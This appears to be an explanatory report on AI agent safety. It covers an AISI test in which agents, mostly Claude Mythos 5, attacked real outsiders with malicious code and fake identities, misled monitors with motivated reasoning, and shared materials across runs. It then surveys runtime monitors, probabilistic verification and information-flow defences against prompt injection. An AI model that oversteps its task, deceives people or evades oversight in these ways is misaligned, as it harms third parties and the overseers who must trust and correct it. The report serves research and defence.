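The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

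AISI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber operations. The agents didn't have to break out of a closed environment to reach the internet.

Some instructions also wrongly barred the agent from a part of the simulated network that the intended solution required, so it could not succeed without breaking a rule. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the agent tried the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI points out that in some runs agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is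 meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

### What 9 runs out of 43 can predict

Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 10% to 36%. If the true rate were 10%, nine or more such runs would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 36%, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. The other five models had no such runs, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each on average. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, nine clean runs can't rule out a rate of 28%.

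The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. If the 43 runs were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 6% to 44%.

Even the wider interval applies only to repeats of the same challenge with the same model, the same mixture of sound and faulty instructions, open internet access and no filters. It doesn't give the chance that an agent answering a law firm's email will deceive a stranger. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

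Anthropic found four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems, during tests built by an outside company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's later scan of about 481 million transcripts from its security tests, other evaluations and training. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Neither 4 in 481 million nor 9 in 43 is a general failure rate. Fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts passed the first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably had no way to reach an outsider. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

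### What the model answered and what it did

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relies on compaction, in which a model writes a summary when the record of a task grows too long for it to process, then continues from that summary. The investigators took the record of the most serious run up to just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and generated a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

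They then used each edited summary in two ways. In some trials, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns while another model generated realistic tool replies, so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 of these continuations at each of nine levels of editing, for a total of 225 per model. In other trials, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

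With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but its actions hardly changed. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 trials. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25. A direct prohibition was far more effective than facts about the victim, but the observed 12% failure rate is not an upper bound. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, an operator would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, not in the model's own summary, and it might work better there.

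The same gap between answer and action appeared in five of the six other models in the main comparison. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether attacking would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

So an organisation can't find out what an agent will do by asking it. The law firm might ask its email agent whether it would ever send a client's file to the other side, and get a correct and well-reasoned no. That answer shows that the model can recognise the rule in a short conversation, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do at the fortieth step of a task that isn't going well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks,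 but they had no access to details of the training and could not test this.

The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators compiled 15 invalid arguments for this claim and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. One was that no responsible exercise would require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This wrongly assumes that the exercise required the attack. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task, so they describe the pattern as "motivated reasoning".

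Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents, which found that the company's monitor would probably have raised no alarm because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable. In the AISI case, however, Anthropic stated that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

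### Anthropic's replays

For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic restarted the same run many times from chosen points in the transcript. From one point before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The situation alone therefore didn't make an attack inevitable. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the other models were continuing from notes that Mythos 5 had written.

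The researchers also edited those notes. A warning that real people could be harmed, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of replays with an attack from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model had described the plan as sound in its progress notes, and it treated that as settled in later replies.

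The timing of the information probably explains why one warning had a large effect in Anthropic's replays and 16 statements had almost none in AISI's. AISI made its edits when the agent was about to submit the code and had already taken steps against the maintainer. In both investigations, the model hardly ever stopped at that stage.

### Rare from the start, nearly certain later

The same behaviour can have a rate of 21% in one test and 83% in another without either being wrong. If an agent can misbehave only after reaching a certain state, then

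P(misbehaviour) = P(reaching the state) × P(misbehaviour from that state).

Suppose an agent hits a dead end in 10% of runs, turns to an outsider's system in 20% of those cases, and then goes through with an attack 83% of the time. It would attack in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.83, or 1.7%, of all runs. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would have about a 19% chance of seeing no attack at all. If removing a tool made dead ends five times as common, the attack rate would rise to 8.3%, even though the model had not changed.

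A rate measured from the start therefore depends on how often the test puts the agent in a difficult situation, and real work may do so more or less often. A rate measured from a late state depends on which state the testers choose. Anthropic chose its starting point from a run that was known to have ended in an attack, so 83% doesn't describe a typical difficult situation. To predict how often an agent will misbehave in use, an organisation needs to know how often the agent gets into difficult situations and how often it misbehaves in them. The first figure has to come from the organisation's own records.

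Late starting points do make rare behaviour much cheaper to study. AISI used them in a larger evaluation of 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason stated for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
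| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

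The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's memory before finishing. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 had a rate of zero in the tests, but its true rate could be as high as about 3%.

The same model can get very different results on different tests. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of AISI's runs, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in an Anthropic assessment the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both tests show an improvement, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge the remaining risk by a factor of 100.

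### Better training or awareness of the test

AISI and Anthropic agree that Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they disagree on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that they were being tested.

Some evidence supports the training explanation. Both organisations found the improvement, using different methods. In AISI's evaluation, the newer models also mostly gave the right reason for stopping, that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited obstacles. Another test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from everything else on a computer. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with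 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

The rival explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and concluded that such suspicions might partly explain its clean record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

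By a rough calculation, test awareness alone could account for the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and exactly like Mythos 5 otherwise. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, its failure rate in the sandbox test would be 4% of Mythos 5's 39%, or 1.6%, which is below the measured 3.1%. The 96% and 39% figures come from different tests and the assumption is extreme, so training may still have made a difference, but the lower failure rate alone can't show whether it did.

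A model's awareness that it is being tested would not harm the test if the model behaved the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company does look for this awareness inside its models. In 43% of one set of test transcripts, a reviewer with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company does little to estimate whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. To measure that, an evaluator would need to change how test-like a scenario seems, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

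A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily in a test, because it treats the victims as unreal. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously. Mythos 5 claimed that its victims were simulated when they were real, and OpenAI has found models expressing the belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of a sample of genuine internal work.

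### An update can reverse the result

Whatever caused the drop from 39% to 3.1%, an organisation that used one model's rate to predict the other's would have been badly wrong. Newer models don't always have lower rates. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attack activity from GPT-6 Astra than from the two earlier OpenAI models. In the table, the rate rises from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for the next model and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

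A clean record is weak support for trusting an agent's next version if the agent failed or gave up because of practical barriers. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in 500 runs, but when it gave up, it mostly cited such barriers. A more capable successor can overcome them, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can look for this by recording the reasons an agent gives for stopping, although those reasons may be unreliable.

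A user can detect a jump of this size with a few tests. If an updated agent misbehaves in 32% of runs, ten independent runs have a 98% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. A short series of runs after every update can therefore catch a large change, but not a rise from one failure in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

### Agents that work together

Most evaluations test one agent at a time. The runs in AISI's exercise were meant to be separate, but one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI lists this among the four most significant behaviours.

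Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk also examined collaboration, along with the agents' behaviour and reasoning, in an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published the researchers' account in August 2026. Tests of a single agent can't show how agents will respond to one another, because no other agent takes part.

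Suppose a firm runs 20 agents that share a folder, and each has a 1% chance per day of saving a note that recommends a forbidden shortcut. If they act independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent saves such a note on a given day. If half of the others then follow it, about ten agents break the rule. Testing each agent alone in an empty folder would reveal the 1% rate but not the copying. To detect the copying, evaluators would have to test the whole group, or at least give a single agent a folder that already contains a bad note.

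### Changes to the tests

The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual outgoing traffic. The evaluation had no real-time monitoring. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after introducing tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and checks on how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. The changes limit what an agent can reach and how long it can act unnoticed, without requiring anyone to predict what the model will do. The incident report had also concluded that good containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits.

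## Checking every action against a rule: runtime monitors on customer-service tasks

An organisation can also use a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action an agent's model requests against a rule and blocks the forbidden ones before they reach the model's tools. The model stays unverified and may request anything, but engineers can verify the monitor if it is conventional code.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, treat the model as an attacker that knows every rule and can plan many steps ahead. Their gate turns each proposed action into logical constraints, and a solver checks these against fixed security rules. In two test scenarios, the gate stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. The core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average in the scenario involving money transfers. The security guarantee holds only if every action passes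 through the gate and the model cannot alter the gate, the solver or the rules. These conditions may not hold if an agent can run commands on the computer that hosts the gate.

### One rule as a state machine

Suppose an airline requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening a booking. Temporal logic, which adds expressions for order in time to ordinary logic, can state the rule as

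¬*read* W *auth*.

Here *read* means that the agent opens a booking, *auth* means that an identity check has succeeded, and ¬ means "not". The operator W, called "weak until", requires the left side to stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. An agent that never confirms the customer's identity must therefore never open a booking.

To enforce this, a monitor only has to remember whether *auth* has happened. It needs two states. In the "locked" state it blocks every attempt to open a booking, and a successful identity check moves it to "unlocked", where it allows them. A short conversation might go as follows:

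| Agent's request | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the booking | Locked | Block | Locked |
| Ask the customer for identification | Locked | Allow | Locked |
| Check the customer's details (they match) | Locked | Allow | Unlocked |
| Open the booking | Unlocked | Allow | Unlocked |

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes the monitor's general cycle. The monitor suspends the requested action, works out which state it would lead to, and tests that state against the policy. If the state is acceptable, the action runs and the monitor saves the new state. Otherwise the monitor discards that state and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

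Under this rule, a customer could still prove that she is Anna and then ask for Ben's booking, and the machine would allow it because it is already unlocked. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep a separate state for each customer *c* and require ¬*read*(*c*) W *auth*(*c*). Even then, the monitor depends on the harness to report correctly that an identity check has succeeded.

### What a monitor can enforce

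Monitors can enforce safety properties, but they often have to remember earlier actions to do so. Wu and colleagues warn of agents that split a forbidden action into harmless-looking parts. If a company limits transfers to €10,000 a day, an agent could send €6,000 twice, and only a monitor that adds up the day's transfers would block the second payment.

Blocking actions can't make an agent do anything useful, so a monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer eventually gets an answer. An agent that can't find a permitted action may stop.

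A runtime monitor can't check noninterference, because that property compares runs and the monitor observes only one. The law firm would have to use a cruder safety property, such as the rule against writing to the network after reading a file. Label-based policies are meant to make such rules less restrictive.

### The verifier-tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied how blocking affects an agent's work. It used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark from the Princeton study. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which anyone can download and which are far smaller than the leading models.

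The researchers compared three designs. A plain agent's tool calls ran immediately. A "triad" agent used the same model, under different instructions, to plan, act and verify. Its verifier could reject an action and give a reason, and the agent could then revise the action. The "triad-safety" agent was the same except that its verifier also had the company's rules. Both verifiers were language models following written instructions, so the study did not test a formal monitor like the two-state machine. After three rejections in a row, the harness ran the last proposed action anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

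Each agent attempted every task three times, which made 2,970 runs in total. A program then searched the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before confirming the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without explicit consent, and using invented details such as a made-up customer number. A run counted as a safe success if the final database was correct and the program found no violation. The table gives the share of all successful runs, followed by the share of safe successes:

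| Model and tasks | Plain agent | Triad | Triad-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail. In that setting, however, the triad-safety agent completed about 74 of 345 runs successfully, and only two of those were safe. Safe success stayed below 5% in every setting but one.

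### Why blocking 94% left so little safe success

The few violations the verifier missed can't explain this result. If every run had contained ten forbidden proposals, and the verifier had caught each one independently with a probability of 94.1%, it would have caught all ten in 54% of runs. The interception rate therefore probably doesn't count the kind of violation that spoiled most of the successes.

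The audit found invented information in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run with the plain agent, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted the made-up identity, and the agent completed the task. A verifier would probably not have stopped the search, because its instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's ID. An agent needs these searches to establish who the customer is. Once a search on invented details succeeds, later actions appear to concern an identified customer. In the two-state machine, the harness has reported *auth* although nobody proved their identity.

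Sah and colleagues put more weight on poor recovery. They argue that verifiers recognise violations well enough, but that agents rarely find a permitted alternative after a rejection. Some of the evidence for this is thin. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after 32% of 25 safety rejections in the airline tasks, and after none of the three in retail. Across both triad designs, runs with verifier rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

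Dantas and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. They attribute this gap to agents trying other unsafe routes after a block. They also list the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but the original results from Sah and colleagues don't support it. Agents without enforcement also had almost no safe successes, and enforcement raised GLM-4-9B's safe successes on airline tasks from one in 150 runs to seven or eight. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the overhead of verification, with 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens per run.

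Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain earlier in the session. It would have stopped the search for John Doe. A conventional monitor can implement the gate because it enforces a safety property. The gate would not stop a customer who supplies somebody else's real name and postcode, because it checks where a detail came from, not whether it belongs to the person in the conversation.

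### Gates that read the database

Conventional code has done better than a prompted verifier in a similar setting. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four small programs, called gates, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Before the agent changes a record, the gates check the request against the current database and the airline's rules. When GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ran without the gates, 78% of its failures produced no error message. The booking system had carried out forbidden changes along with permitted ones, so neither the agent nor its operator had any sign of a problem.

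The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second series of runs with new random seeds showed almost the same improvement. The share of tasks the model would complete on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Blocking helped because an agent can still complete a task correctly after a gate refuses an action, but not after it wrongly cancels a booking.

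In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. The gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and the ungated ones in at most one of 16. The gate checks the booking rather than the customer's story, so persuasion has no effect on it.

A deterministic gate can still repeat the same mistake. In the audit, the gate for baggage allowances blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were legitimate, while the gate for cancellations blocked 161, all correctly. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent makes progress. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly hit the same refusal and failed all five attempts. If a gate crashes, it lets the action through, which avoids needless refusals in customer service but would be a poor choice where an attacker might be able to crash it.

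A gate adds little if the tool already enforces the rule. On eight retail tasks where the shop's software rejects forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% without the gate to 57.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a bug in their gate.

Another approach is to steer the agent to a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that does this by applying temporal rules while the model is still writing its tool call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The results for Agent-C and the airline gates suggest that enforcement need not make an agent less useful when the rules are exact and the agent has a permitted way to proceed.

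### From plain language to a rule

Someone has to write those exact rules. The low translation scores that Dantas and colleagues cite come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Models had to translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as turning two stacks of blocks upside down, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a problem that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the description. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training for the task, reached 34.2%.

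These percentages are a poor guide to what an organisation should expect today, because they come from 2024 models working on puzzles in three toy domains, not on security rules. Many of the errors were also matters of form. The models kept adding type declarations that the domain didn't use, and their scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations.

Organisations will still need to check translations even with better models. Zuo and colleagues could score each translation automatically because they had a correct version to compare it with, which an organisation writing its first rule does not have. In *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with runtime enforcement, turning the policy documents of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks into formal rules took a few hours each, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. That is a modest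 amount of work for a short written policy, but a law firm whose confidentiality rules are partly unwritten would need to do more.

The wider evidence on specifying and enforcing rules for agents is also weak. In their review, Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. These seven include the translation scores and the verifier-tax result, each of which rests on one benchmark. The review is also incomplete. When three of the review's team screened a repeated search, they agreed on 11 eligible studies that were missing from the original 38, and ten of those 11 had already appeared when the first search took place.

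### Rules that depend on uncertain judgements

A monitor can look up whether a booking is refundable, but to tell whether a message contains sensitive personal data, it usually has only a classifier's probability. The simplest solution is to treat anything above a threshold, say 50%, as sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* shows how this can fail when a request combines several messages. Suppose a request draws on two messages, with a 45% chance that the first is sensitive and a 25% chance that the second is. Each is below the threshold, so the monitor allows the request. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not.

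The paper's method instead computes an upper limit on the probability that the whole sequence of actions breaks the rule. In its main example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive passages from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends it to an outside supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaves the company if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

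If these three events are independent, the failed redaction of a sensitive file A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance of a leak is then

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains, so that every failure coincides with a sensitive file A. The probability of both then rises from 0.09 to 0.1. In the worst case, these failures never coincide with a sensitive file B, and the two risks add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, but a monitor that calculated the risk as if the events were independent would allow it.

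The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, a calculation that assumes the runs fail independently lowers the failure probability from 10% to 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%.

Finding the exact worst case requires checking every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. The paper's faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes fewer than 500 numbers for 30 facts. The resulting limit may be higher than the true worst case but never lower. The method can therefore block actions unnecessarily, but if the limit is below the company's threshold, so is the true risk. In tests with agents that used a command line and other tools, the method balanced security and useful work better than earlier methods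 and needed little computation.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that go into it. The paper suggests testing a redaction tool on representative documents and using an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. If the tests produce no failures, the 3/*n* rule gives this limit. The paper also assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads outsiders' messages, because an attacker may be able to word a document so that the classifier misses the personal data in it.

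### Containing the worst case

A guarantee that uses no probabilities avoids the problem of attackers who change them. Metere aims for one in the verification of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill comes with a list *D* of declared capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. If *C*(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the record τ of a session, containment requires

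*C*(τ) ⊆ *D*

for every session the harness admits, whatever the model asks for.

Besides analysing the scripts in advance, the method uses a type checker to reject any tool request whose capability has not been declared. It then checks every possible short sequence of requests. With ten declared capabilities and one extra category for everything else, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests, few enough for a computer to check them all. The check considers only which capability each request uses, so it doesn't matter that the language model can produce endlessly varied text.

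For the same reason, containment cannot settle most questions about confidentiality. If *D* includes sending email, an email with a meeting date and an email with a client's salary list use the same capability. Containment can establish that email is the only way data can leave the system, and a probabilistic monitor can then estimate the risk of each message.

### Layers with probabilistic contracts

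Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe agents need several layers of checks because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care setting that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, a first layer can check the plan against its instructions and the house rules, such as not entering during rest periods. A second layer can find that one room is closed for a clinical procedure only after observing the building. A third layer has to control the robot's movements as they happen.

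Each layer has a contract. If its assumptions hold, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee is what the next layer assumes. Writing *U*, *O* and *F* for the guarantees on the plan, the surroundings and the execution, the probability that all three hold is

P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*).

If each factor is 0.99, their product is about 0.97. If an engineer knows only that each guarantee holds 99% of the time overall, but not how the failures are related, the probability that all three hold is still at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97. At the law firm's 500 emails a day, that would allow up to 15 expected failures daily, so such contracts need far higher probabilities to protect secrets.

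Bensalem and colleagues go further and claim that any deployed language-model agent needs at least three layers. They argue that a single monitor that repeats its checks as new information arrives still contains the three stages inside one component, so whether one monitor is enough depends partly on where you draw the boundaries. The case for exactly three is stronger for robots than for an email agent, which has no physical movements to control. The firm could still check the agent's plan separately from the finished email and its recipient, because the email's text doesn't exist when the agent makes its plan.

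Engineers also lack a dependable way to obtain the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues list three unsolved problems: estimating the probabilities from runs whose steps depend on one another, keeping the contracts valid as conditions change, and extending them to groups of agents.

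## Tracking secrets with labels: Microsoft's FIDES

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label attached as the data moves. It can therefore distinguish an email with a meeting date from one with a client's salary list, which a monitor that only checks which tools an agent uses can't do. Computer scientists developed the method for conventional programs in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Ordinary code in the harness attaches and checks the labels, so the outcome of a check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

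### Two labels on every piece of data

Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which determines who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. For example, the law firm's salary list is secret and trusted, while a page from a stranger's website is public and untrusted.

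When someone combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. With ⊔ for "combined with", the rules are

public ⊔ secret = secret and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

Mathematicians call a set of labels a lattice, roughly speaking, if any two labels have a least strict label that covers both. Pairing a trust label with a secrecy label gives four combinations. The least strict is (trusted, public) and the strictest is (untrusted, secret). Neither (trusted, secret) nor (untrusted, public) is stricter than the other, and combining them gives (untrusted, secret).

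A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. Combined data is then open only to people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers emails. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has sent a message of his own. A reply that the agent writes after reading both emails has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

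so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

The harness stops the reply to Marco even if it contains no sales figures. Nobody can reliably trace which of a model's inputs influenced a given sentence, so FIDES treats every input as if it did. This approach is sound but crude. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the risk of "label explosion", in which nearly everything gets the strictest label and the labels become useless.

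A policy compares the labels with what a tool may do. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- *Trusted action*: the agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so on the basis of trusted data alone.
- *Permitted flow*: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

An organisation can require calls to a tool to satisfy both rules, or accept either one. If it accepts either, a trusted user can have the agent release a secret on purpose, but a stranger's email can't cause the release. Specialists call this robust declassification.

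### A hostile email, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks the firm's agent to summarise this week's emails on a case and send the summary to a partner. One of the emails comes from a stranger and tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the newest message to an outside address. The firm requires both rules for sending email. The harness keeps a label for the model's context, meaning everything the model has read so far:

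| Step | Event | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lawyer types the request | Trusted, public |
| 2 | The model asks to read the inbox, and the harness allows it | Trusted, public |
| 3 | The emails enter the context, including the hostile one | Untrusted, secret |
| 4 | The model obeys the stranger and requests an email to the outside address | Untrusted, secret |
| 5 | The harness compares the labels with the policy and refuses | Untrusted, secret |

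The refusal in step 5 depends only on the labels. The harness refuses the email however the attacker words the message and however often it misleads the model. This makes the method attractive for agents that behave differently from run to run.

But the harness also blocks the summary email that the lawyer asked for, because the model's request to send it would come from the same untrusted context. With labels alone, an agent that has read a stranger's email can do little else until the task ends.

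### Hiding data from the model that plans

FIDES reduces this problem with the dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and the related system CaMeL also uses. One model, the planner, chooses the actions. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the content. A second model, the quarantined model, can read the content but has no tools, and its answers also go into variables.

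The planner can now handle the lawyer's request in three steps:

1. Read the emails and store them in the variable #emails.
2. Ask the quarantined model to summarise #emails and store the result in #summary.
3. Send #summary to the partner.

No outsider's text has reached the planner, so its context is still trusted. The summary is untrusted, but a firm can allow untrusted text in the body of a message while requiring that the choice of tool and recipient be trusted. The hostile email may still spoil the summary; Costa and colleagues mention that it could make the quarantined model return an empty one. If the emails are secret and the partner isn't among their permitted readers, the firm's policy must also allow a trusted request to release them.

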